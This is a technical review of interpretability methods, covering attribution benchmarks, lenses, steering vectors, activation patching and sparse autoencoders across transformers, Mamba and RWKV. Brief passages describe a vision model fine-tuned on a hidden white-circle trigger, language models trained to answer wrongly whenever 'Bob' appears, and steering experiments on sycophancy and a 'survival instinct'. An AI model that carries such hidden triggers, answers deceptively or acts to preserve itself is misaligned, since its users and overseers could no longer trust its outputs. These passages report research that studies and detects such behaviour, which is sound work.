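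Faithfulness Correlation could not separate the methods, whose average scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.09. To save computing time, Nishankar and colleagues hid only 20 sets of pixels per image instead of the software's default of 100, and each set covered less than half a percent of the image. With 20 samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scores for single images had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, so they were close to pure noise. Hiding more and larger sets might give a clearer answer.

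The Faithfulness Estimate did slightly better, but its p-value rises to 0.055 after correction for five tests. Grad-CAM's score on it also changed sign, from 0.23 on ResNet-50 to −0.09 on MaxViT-S. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence about which parts of an image the heatmaps highlight than about whether they reflect what the models compute.

### Do slower methods buy anything?

Nishankar and colleagues base their case against the slower output-only methods on a plot of average Pointing Game scores against running time. The averages support their case, since LIME takes about 70 times as long as SmoothGrad and scores almost the same. But these averages are taken over eight backbones, so they don't show how much a method's score varies from one backbone to another.

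| Method | Average Pointing Game score | Worst backbone | Best backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| VarGrad | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

LIME never scored below 0.80, and this consistency across architectures may partly justify its extra computation. Not all output-only methods are this consistent, since occlusion and RISE varied about as much as SmoothGrad. Consistency also matters less to someone who knows which architecture they have, because they can choose a method that suits it. Using SmoothGrad on the two linear-attention models and Grad-CAM on the rest gives a worst score of 0.84, with a small fraction of LIME's computation.

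LIME looks weaker on other measures. It had the lowest average Faithfulness Estimate of the 11 methods, and its heatmaps changed much more than SmoothGrad's when the image changed slightly. Nishankar and colleagues never calculated dense-mask scores for LIME, RISE or occlusion, so their claim about computation depends on the measure they trust less. Whether LIME is also steady on the stricter dense-mask measure is unknown.

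### Limits of the benchmark

The backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences between them. Nishankar and colleagues used public pretrained models, whose training may also differ. They used only one network, ResNet-50, to represent all convolutional networks.

The benchmark used a single seed for the random methods, and a few images can dominate the results. VarGrad's average Max-Sensitivity was 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2. The paper suggests that this is because noise pushes tokens across the edges of Swin's attention windows, but it does not test this explanation. With only eight backbones, two methods must differ by more than five places in average rank for the difference to be statistically significant. The benchmark includes no human judgments of the heatmaps and no breakdown by type of object.

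Some of the scores may also come from fewer images than the stated 1,000. All 33 Pointing Game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. This would always happen with 50 images, but almost never with 1,000. With only 50 images, a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04, and this noise alone would lower the correlations between rankings.

### Other benchmarks find more agreement

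Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 methods on 20 measures. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and EfficientNet-b0) and DeiT, a plain vision transformer, for photographs, retinal scans and aerial images. They also tested three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Within each kind of data, they found that rankings usually carried over well between architectures. However, class activation methods varied more than the rest, and layer-wise relevance propagation ranked differently on convolutional networks and transformers. They used an older relevance rule for the transformers, so this difference in ranking may not apply to AttnLRP.

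This fits the recalculated correlations above, where class activation maps cause most of the problems. Klein and colleagues did not test linear attention, which is the worst case.

The two benchmarks disagree about GradientSHAP, which Klein and colleagues call Expected Gradients. Klein and colleagues rate it among the best for faithfulness and robustness, while Nishankar and colleagues found it significantly less stable than RISE. The choice of measures explains part of the difference. In Klein and colleagues' tests on images, which did not include RISE, GradientSHAP ranked first of 17 methods on three measures of relative stability but only seventh on Max-Sensitivity, the one stability measure both groups used. Klein and colleagues also found that measures of the same quality often give conflicting results. For occlusion and gradient times input, the measures agreed significantly better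 than random rankings in only about 27% of cases.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) test faithfulness more cleanly in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide an image into 16 patches, delete one at a time, and measure how far the class score drops. A method does well if it ranks the patches in the same order as the score drops do. To avoid missingness bias, they first fine-tuned each model on images, half of which had one random patch missing. ResNet-50's accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%.

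In a comparison of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the order of the methods stayed fairly stable, but their scores changed. Relative to ResNet-50, most methods scored higher on VGG-16 and lower on ViT-B/16. A method can therefore keep its place in the ranking and still give much less faithful explanations on a new model. The best general method on ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients with a random baseline, reached a correlation of only 0.26.

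Hesse and colleagues also found that scores fell within the ResNet family as the networks grew from 18 layers to 152, and that most methods did worse on a wider ResNet-50. Because the models in the 2026 benchmark vary in size, size could explain some of the decline from ResNet to transformer. In Hesse and colleagues' tests, removing batch normalization, a step that rescales activations using statistics from many images, raised the scores.

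Their results also suggest that the 2026 benchmark may have put methods that assign negative values at a disadvantage by using absolute values for every method. On ResNet-50, taking absolute values cut the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.20 to 0.11, because a patch that lowers the class score then looks as important as one that raises it. Grad-CAM never assigns negative values, so it is unaffected.

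*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) found a similar pattern on text. It compared explanation methods on a convolutional network, a transformer and an LSTM, which reads text in order and carries information forward in a memory. Gradient-based methods came first or second on all three architectures and all three tasks. On two of the tasks, explanations of the convolutional network scored highest and those of the transformer lowest. The paper suggests that methods may work less well on large, complex models. The transformers of 2020 were small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's language models.

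### Moving a trained explainer to another model

Trained explainers such as FastSHAP may need retraining for every new model. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether an explainer trained for one vision transformer could work on another.

Their explainer, AHA, takes an image and a class and produces a heatmap in one pass. Training works as follows.

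1. AHA produces a heatmap, and the software averages it over the cells of a grid.
2. The software ranks the cells, using a smooth approximation of sorting so that gradients can pass through it.
3. It hides the cells from the top of the ranking down, then reveals them in the same order on a blank image.
4. It adjusts AHA so that the model's confidence falls quickly in the first case and rises quickly in the second.

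Training for ViT-B/16 takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Schinagl and colleagues swapped the explainers of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, two models that cut images into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The scores below, for correctly classified images, are the average confidence while revealing cells minus the average while hiding them.

| Model being explained | Its own explainer | The other model's explainer | The other's, after refinement |
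|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.737 |

After the swap, AHA's heatmaps lost 9% on ViT-B/16 and 5.5% on ViT-B/32. Those from MDA, a slower method that optimizes each heatmap separately, lost 24% and 14% after the same swap. Refinement, which runs three more training steps on the image using the new model's gradients, more than made up for AHA's loss. It took about half a second per image on ViT-B/16.

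Schinagl and colleagues say that the refined explainer sometimes surpasses the native one, but they compare it with an unrefined native explainer. After the same three refinement steps, ViT-B/16's own explainer scored 0.756 in a closely matching test, slightly ahead of the borrowed one. Refinement also optimizes the quantity that the test measures. On a measure that depends on both the size and the order of the scores, the borrowed explainer lost 11.5% on ViT-B/16, and refinement reduced the loss only to 9.3%.

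Without refinement, AHA uses only the image and the class to produce a heatmap, so an explainer reused from another model gives the same heatmap regardless of how the new model behaves. Reuse works when both models rely on the same parts of the image, as two closely related transformers often do.

Models from different families may differ more. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) reports tests of heatmaps made with one model on other models. Models of the same type were more alike. Heatmaps from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, did much worse when the test revealed their top-ranked regions to older convolutional networks. Transformers trained to imitate another model (distillation) were closer to convolutional networks than other transformers were. Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate AHA explainer for ConvNeXt and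 did not try moving an explainer between a convolutional network and a transformer.

They also built a case in which AHA, trained on one model, gives the wrong heatmap for another. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on images in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle, and the altered model learned to use the circle. AHA, trained on the original model, highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle. Over five refinement steps, the heatmap shifted to the circle.

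## Lenses, steering and patching in language models that are not transformers

The attribution methods covered so far score a model's inputs. Other methods work on the vectors inside a language model, either decoding them partway through the network or changing them to see how that affects the output. Lenses, steering vectors and activation patching are three common examples. They became popular on transformers, and researchers have since tried them on Mamba and RWKV.

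### The logit lens and the tuned lens

After the last layer, a language model normalizes the vector in the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to the vector h from a middle layer:

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) · U.

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing. It requires a residual stream and an output matrix that can meaningfully decode the state at every layer, but no attention or training.

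The logit lens gives poor results even on some transformers that have both parts. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on GPT-Neo, BLOOM or the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

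They identified two causes. The later layers may add something other than zero on average, and different layers may represent the same information in different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

Suppose a middle layer's vector is (2, 1), where the entries are the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". Ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 73%. If the later layers add (0, 2) on average, the tuned lens can learn that value as its bias b, which changes the scores to (2, 3) and gives "Rome" a probability of 73%.

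Training adjusts A and b to match the model's final predictions rather than the correct next token, so it does little to teach the lens facts that the model hasn't learned. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, but an unrelated model needs a new lens.

Both lenses assume that normalization comes before each block, so that the residual stream is a simple running sum. BERT normalizes after each block, which rescales the sum every time. Mamba therefore suits the lenses better than BERT in this respect, although BERT is a transformer.

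### Why Mamba's early layers repeat the input

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba (790 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. They compared these models with Pythia transformers trained on the same text collection, the Pile. As on transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity (meaning better text prediction) than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

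The logit lens gave similar results on Mamba and RWKV in the later layers, but much worse results on Mamba in the early layers. Paulo and colleagues attribute this difference to Mamba's tied embeddings, which use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores.

Let e(t) be the embedding of the current token t. In the first layers the residual stream is close to e(t), so the lens gives each token w a score of roughly e(w) · e(t). If the embeddings have similar lengths, this product is largest when w = t. After "dog", the lens therefore predicts another "dog", which is rarely the next word. A model with a separate output matrix does not have this built-in bias.

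Tying embeddings is a design choice that transformers can also make. BLOOM and OPT tie theirs, which fits the repeated tokens that Belrose and colleagues saw. But GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, and the logit lens works fairly well on it, so tying can't be the whole explanation. In an example from the smallest Mamba, even the tuned lens repeated the input in the early layers. This is surprising because the lens's trained matrix could map each token to the tokens that usually follow it.

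### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour while it runs. The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, takes pairs of examples that do and don't show a behaviour, and averages the activations at some layer over each group:

v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite).

During generation, the user adds c · v to the residual stream at that layer. A positive c should encourage the behaviour and a negative c should discourage it. Steering requires a vector that later layers take as input, but not an output matrix or named components. It works best if the behaviour corresponds to a consistent direction.

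Paulo and colleagues tested the recipe by comparing Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same data, and RWKV-v5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat. They first fine-tuned every model except Llama on the same chat data. Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed one of seven behaviours, such as hallucination, sycophancy or a survival instinct. The value of c usually ranged from −3 to 3.

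Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on BTLM, and it hardly affected sycophancy or refusal on either model. For some behaviours, steering also had a smaller but more consistent effect on RWKV than on Llama. The comparison between Mamba and BTLM is more informative, because Llama's chat training differed from RWKV's. All these figures come from whichever layer had the largest effect, so they overstate the effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance.

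In recurrent models, the hidden state can be steered as well. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector for the state in the same way, and it worked on both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, probably because changing the residual stream already alters the state. In one demonstration, they subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half the difference to RWKV's state just before its reply. The model then generated its story about dogs in French.

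They also tested whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could find the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and incorrectly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and a simpler difference-in-means probe scored 0.78 and 0.75. A probe on contrasting pairs is listed at 0.76 on Mamba and 0.52 on BTLM, but the 0.52 is probably a misprint, since BTLM's 11 task scores for that probe average 0.71.

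### Steering state-space models in 2026

Newer results suggest that how a model is steered matters at least as much as its architecture. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tests two edits meant to make a model report a target instead of a source. One, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from the source direction toward the target direction, even when the activation along the source direction is negative. The other, coordinate exchange, uses the same prompts and edits the same places.

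| Model | Type | Coordinate exchange | Sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | – | 298 of 399 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | State-space model | – | 426 of 446 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | State-space model | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 |
| Nemotron | Hybrid | 130 of 621 | 621 of 621 |

Testing only coordinate exchange on Mamba-2 might have suggested that the model was hard to steer. The edit changed both the residual stream and the state in the recurrent models but only the residual stream in Pythia, so the recurrent models' higher success rates don't show that they are easier to steer than transformers. Editing only the state also produced the improvement.

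In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied activations instead of adding to them. Mamba has no attention heads to steer, so they used its implicit attention weights to average hidden states into one vector per layer. They looked for a layer where information seemed to pass through a bottleneck (layer 20 in the smallest Mamba), picked out the entries that varied most across inputs, and multiplied these by 5 or 2. Across seven models and six benchmarks, performance rose by an average of 8.27% without tuning for each task.

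Mohan and colleagues attribute the gain to relieving a bottleneck in a small number of activation subspaces. But in the smallest Mamba, their procedure selected 668 of the 768 subspaces (87%). The intervention therefore amplifies most of a layer, and a general increase in that layer's influence could explain the improvement just as well. The intervention also doesn't steer the model toward any particular behaviour.

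### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find the parts of a model that cause an output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used it to find where Mamba recalls facts. Each test takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan played, and the software saves its activations.
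2. In the corrupted run, the prompt names Pelé instead, so the answer changes from basketball to soccer.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Pelé prompt again, but the software replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that activation is

(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted),

where p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.65 in the patched run, the effect is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, so this one activation restores 80% of the difference.

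Researchers can patch any activation that software can save and replace, so patching works on almost any network. But to interpret the results, they need components with separate functions. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers (MLPs) process each token separately. A Mamba block combines both functions in its convolution, recurrence and gate, and an output matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

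#### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b on 400 facts. In both models, patching the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers.

The output of Mamba's convolution and recurrence played the same role as attention in transformers, with strong effects only at the second place. No part of Mamba matched the transformer's feed-forward layers, which have strong effects only at the first place. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak.

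They then tried to change facts with ROME, a method developed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. To store a new value, it adds a matrix Δ chosen so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. The simplest choice is Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk), since Δk is then exactly v − Wk. ROME is also designed to avoid changing other facts.

In a transformer, ROME edits a feed-forward matrix. Mamba has none, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of the three large matrices in its blocks, using 2,000 examples. Edits to all three could store new facts in a range of early and middle layers, but editing the output matrix worked best. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers.

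Another transformer method, attention knock-out, transferred only partly to Mamba. It removes one attention weight to test whether information flows directly from one token to another. Removing one weight from Mamba's implicit attention matrix would not fully separate two tokens, because the convolution and an activation function have already mixed neighbouring tokens. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the path through these operations with an average value, which blocks its influence on every later token. Their results resembled those for transformers, but they couldn't tell which later token used the information.

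They speculate that reading text from left to right leads language models of any architecture to recall facts at the end of a subject's name. The similarity between the two models supports this, but both were trained on the Pile, so shared training data may also have contributed to the similarity.

#### A known circuit in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2's attention heads. A prompt is something like "Ann, Ben and Cal went to the shop. Cal and Ann gave a book to", and the correct completion is "Ben". The paper uses a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, which completes about 96% of such prompts correctly.

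Patching suggested that layer 39 was important. Its convolution shifts information about each name one token forward, and its recurrence carries that information to the last token, where later layers use it to produce an answer. To test this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took the activations entering the recurrence, subtracted the average activation for one name and added the average for another. The model switched to the intended answer more than 95% of the time.

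The circuit is incomplete. In a search for the smallest sets of layers that had to move information between tokens, every set included layers 15 and 39, but the researchers did not work out what layer 15 does or why the convolution shifts the names. Layer 39's recurrence runs in many channels at once, which makes the layer a larger unit than an attention head and the circuit less detailed than one made of individual heads.

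### Which layers matter

Patching and steering both involve choosing a layer, and experience with transformers may be a poor guide to that choice in other architectures. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) distinguish a layer's necessity, which is how much the model's error rises when they bypass the layer, from its plasticity, which is how much its weights change during fine-tuning. They ranked each model's layers by both measures and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

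The correlation was negative for every transformer of up to 14 billion parameters that Abbes and colleagues tested. In these models, early layers were the most necessary, while late layers changed the most. The correlation was positive for most Mamba models and reached 0.54 for RWKV. When they fine-tuned transformers on two tasks in a row, changing only the most plastic layers caused more forgetting of the first task than changing only the least plastic ones. On Mamba models, the choice of layers made no significant difference.

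The contrast may not hold for large models. The correlation was close to zero for transformers with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and −0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers. The best evidence that architecture matters comes from within one hybrid model, Zamba2. Its attention blocks make up 17% of the layers and received 36% of the fine-tuning changes, but accounted for only 10% of the necessity.

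### What does not carry over

In their survey of interpretability research, Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have applied several of these methods to state-space models with varying success. They list questions that research on transformers has not answered, such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace a cause through successive updates to that state. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once over repeated steps, so the next-token probability that most patching experiments measure does not summarize their behaviour.

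Patching can also be harder to interpret in some transformers. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small networks (experts) in a layer. Barez and colleagues warn that patching one layer can change which experts later layers use.

Suppose a later router picks one of two experts, and their scores are 0.51 and 0.49. A patch that lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 makes the router pick the other expert. The output may then change a great deal, even though the patched activation carried little information about the answer. A researcher could repeat the patched run with the original choice of experts held fixed and compare the results. This would separate the effect of switching experts from the other effects of the patch, but it might force the model into a combination of activations and experts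 that never occurs naturally.

### Software and conversion errors

Even when a method suits a model, someone has to connect it to the model's code. Most researchers get open models from Hugging Face, where the same parts have different names in different models. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.layers`. Three libraries deal with this in different ways.

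TransformerLens originally rebuilt every model in one standard format, so the same analysis code worked on all of them. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work to add and that any difference from the original code could cause bugs. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and uses an adapter to give its parts standard names. The rebuilt format still works, but the next major version will remove it, according to the *Model Tables* page.

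nnsight lets researchers read and change activations in a model's original code, and it runs on any PyTorch model. The user has to know what each part is called. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, adds standard names on top of nnsight, along with ready-made lenses and steering.

| Library | Approach | Coverage | State-space models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | Rebuilds the model | About two dozen families at release | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a separate library, MambaLens |
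| TransformerLens 3 | Adapter around the original code | More than 50 families and 9,000 models | Experimental support for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and some hybrids |
| nnsight | Direct access to the original code | Any PyTorch model | Yes, using the model's own names |
| nnterp | Standard names on top of nnsight | More than 50 models in 16 or 21 families (the paper gives both figures) | None on the tested list |

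The standard names in nnterp are based on the transformer. The library expects every layer to contain an attention module and a feed-forward module, and a Mamba block has neither. According to the TransformerLens documentation, its Mamba adapters reproduce the original outputs exactly. The general benchmark suite in TransformerLens excludes state-space models because its tests depend on a transformer's structure, so the adapters have their own tests.

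#### Errors that output checks miss

Comparing a rebuilt model's outputs with the original's will often reveal mistakes in the rebuild. Other changes alter the activations but not the outputs. For example, the old TransformerLens format by default folded the scale factors in layer normalization into the next weight matrix. If a normalized value of 1 has a scale of 2 and a weight of 3, the original model passes on 2 and multiplies it by 3, while the folded version passes on 1 and multiplies it by 6. Both give 6, but a steering vector computed at that point in one version would be the wrong size for the other.

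The old format also subtracted the mean from everything a layer wrote to the residual stream. This doesn't change the output of a model whose normalization removes the mean anyway, but many newer models use normalization that doesn't. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, version 3 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old processing. Rerunning an old experiment without that setting may therefore produce different activations from the same model.

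Using the original code also carries risks, because that code can change. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library changed Qwen and Llama layers to return a single array of activations instead of a tuple (a list of several items). Analysis code often took the first item of the tuple to get the activations for all the prompts in a batch. With the new array, the same instruction returns only the first prompt's activations, and the program may continue without an error.

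nnterp caught this change on the day of the release because it tests each model when loading it. It checks that activations have the expected shape, that changing them affects the output and, if the user has turned on access to attention, that each token's attention weights add up to one. Mamba's implicit attention weights would fail the last test even if the software read them correctly, because they have no fixed total.

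## Sparse autoencoders: a portable procedure with a result tied to one model

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful directions in a model's activations. Unlike steering vectors, sparse autoencoders don't require examples of a behaviour chosen in advance. Researchers turned to this method because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It builds on decades of work on sparse coding, according to Barez and colleagues.

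### How a sparse autoencoder works

Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes a strength for each feature i, and the decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the vector:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),  x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the direction that triggers the feature and dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The dᵢ together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all these values to minimize

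|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The length of each dᵢ must be limited, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every dᵢ. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

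After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "mentions of dogs".

These formulas require only a vector, so the procedure works on a transformer, a Mamba model or a convolutional network. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues used the same settings for a transformer and a Mamba model, with 24,576 features for vectors of 768 entries.

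### Why the dictionary does not travel

Suppose a model's hidden vector has two entries, h₁ and h₂. The first measures how much a text is about dogs, and the second measures how French it is. The model's output is 2h₁ + h₂. A sparse autoencoder has learned the features "dog", with direction (1, 0), and "French", with direction (0, 1).

Rotating the hidden space by 90 degrees turns (h₁, h₂) into g = (−h₂, h₁). Changing the output formula to 2g₂ − g₁ then keeps the output equal to 2h₁ + h₂ for every input.

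| Text | Original vector | Old dictionary finds | Rotated vector | Old dictionary finds | Output of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, about dogs | (3, 0) | Dog, 3 | (0, 3) | French, 3 | 6 |
| French, no dogs | (0, 2) | French, 2 | (−2, 0) | Nothing | 2 |

The two models compute the same function, but the old dictionary doesn't work on the rotated one. The error on the English text is harder to notice, because the dictionary reconstructs (0, 3) perfectly but gives it the wrong label. Rotating the dictionary too, so that "dog" becomes (0, 1) and "French" becomes (−1, 0), fixes both errors.

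The same change is possible in many real transformers. Each layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, and both can absorb a rotation. Normalization that only divides by the vector's length also allows the rotation, once its scale factors have been folded into the next matrix. Dictionaries therefore lack implementation invariance. Ordinary training doesn't produce exact rotations, but nothing makes two runs from different random starting points put "dog" in the same direction.

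Each layer also needs its own dictionary, so the method takes a lot of computation. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues needed about three days on one graphics processor to train one autoencoder on the final layers of three vision models. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Zhu and Luo did a similar job in 33 hours on a faster processor.

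Large language models need much bigger dictionaries. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. At Wang and colleagues' ratio of 32 features per entry, each layer's autoencoder would have 131,072 features and about 1.07 billion weights. Covering every layer would take about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model has.

### Do different architectures learn the same features?

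If two models have similar features, it may be possible to translate one model's dictionary for the other instead of training a new one. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each block, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

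They ran the same search on three other pairs for comparison.

| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.74 |
| Pythia features with those of a Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia features with a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Pythia neurons with Mamba neurons | Near 0 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed did. Matching features also occurred at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually had its best match around Mamba's layer 8. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations. Even two dictionaries for the same weights differ somewhat, as their average correlation of 0.81 shows.

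The true effect of architecture may be a little larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers as the other Pythia model, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba, which made a high best score more likely.

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.95, but many of these are very simple. Features with correlations near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models receive the same tokens, and the residual stream begins as the token's embedding, so this agreement may require little learning. Comparing dictionaries from untrained models would show how much of it comes from the input alone. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

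Even with these caveats, the study is good evidence that the two small models represent much of the same information. But both were trained on the same data, so the study doesn't show that models trained on different text would agree as closely.

### A 99.98% match

A September 2026 study reports even closer agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active on each token, and scored pairs by Jaccard similarity:

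J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active).

A Mamba feature counted as "aligned" if its best Pythia match scored above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features passed. The three exceptions responded to formatting, such as slashes in web addresses.

This result is much weaker than it sounds. The best scores were only 0.234 to 0.412, so even the closest pair of features were active together on 41% of the tokens where either was active. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.35 after seeing this range, and they had no control to show what unrelated features would score.

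Chance could produce scores like these. If one Pythia feature is active on almost every token, its Jaccard score with any Mamba feature is roughly the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. If each Mamba feature were active on 35–41% of tokens, that one Pythia feature would "align" with all of them. The paper doesn't report how often the features are active, so chance can't be ruled out. A simple control would be to shift one model's activations by a thousand tokens and repeat the search.

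The lack of high scores is also suspicious. If both dictionaries had a feature for opening brackets, that pair should score close to 1, and Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches of this kind. Counting every activation above zero, however faint, may have hidden such matches.

Nagaraj and colleagues also used dictionaries of different sizes: they trained one with 12,288 features for Mamba but used an existing one with 32,768 for Pythia. They acknowledge that the larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more possible matches, which may inflate the result. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same dictionary size for every layer of both models.

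### Shared features do not guarantee that methods transfer

Nagaraj and colleagues infer that circuit analysis, causal tracing (a form of activation patching) and feature steering are "likely transferable to SSMs with high fidelity". This doesn't follow, even if the features match, because a method may depend on something other than a model's features. Attention knock-out, for example, requires attention weights between individual tokens, and two models can share a feature for "dog" even if only one of them has such weights.

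Wang and colleagues' study of a circuit shows the difference. Language models can continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position. A second head, called an induction head, uses that information to find what followed the earlier A.

Mamba does the same job with different components. Its convolution combines A and B at the token after B, and the recurrence in layer 17 carries the result forward until A appears again. When Wang and colleagues patched layer 17, replacing its state with one from a different pattern, the score for B fell by 8 to 10 points. Patching any other layer lowered it by no more than about 2. A search for induction heads alone would have missed this algorithm, but it could be found by patching, which doesn't depend on heads.

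Two models with similar features may also respond differently to the same intervention. Mohan and colleagues disturbed parts that they had linked to factual knowledge in a Mamba model and a transformer. Mamba's predictions got worse for all nine types of fact, such as capitals and record labels, but the transformer's got worse for only two. The disturbances may not have been equally strong, so this is only weak evidence that the models store facts differently.

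### Five attempts to carry features across

Some researchers try to avoid training a separate dictionary for every model by training one autoencoder on several models at once. Others do so by learning a map from one model's activations to another's.

| Method | What it learns | Models tested | Main difference between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Paired dictionaries for two models | Llama and Qwen; GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek version of Qwen | Model family |
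| Universal sparse autoencoder | A code from any one model that can reconstruct all of them | Three vision transformers | Training method |
| GB-SAE | One shared dictionary, plus a private one for each model | Vision transformers and ConvNeXt | Architecture |
| Stitching | A linear map between two models' activations | Pairs from Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 | Size |
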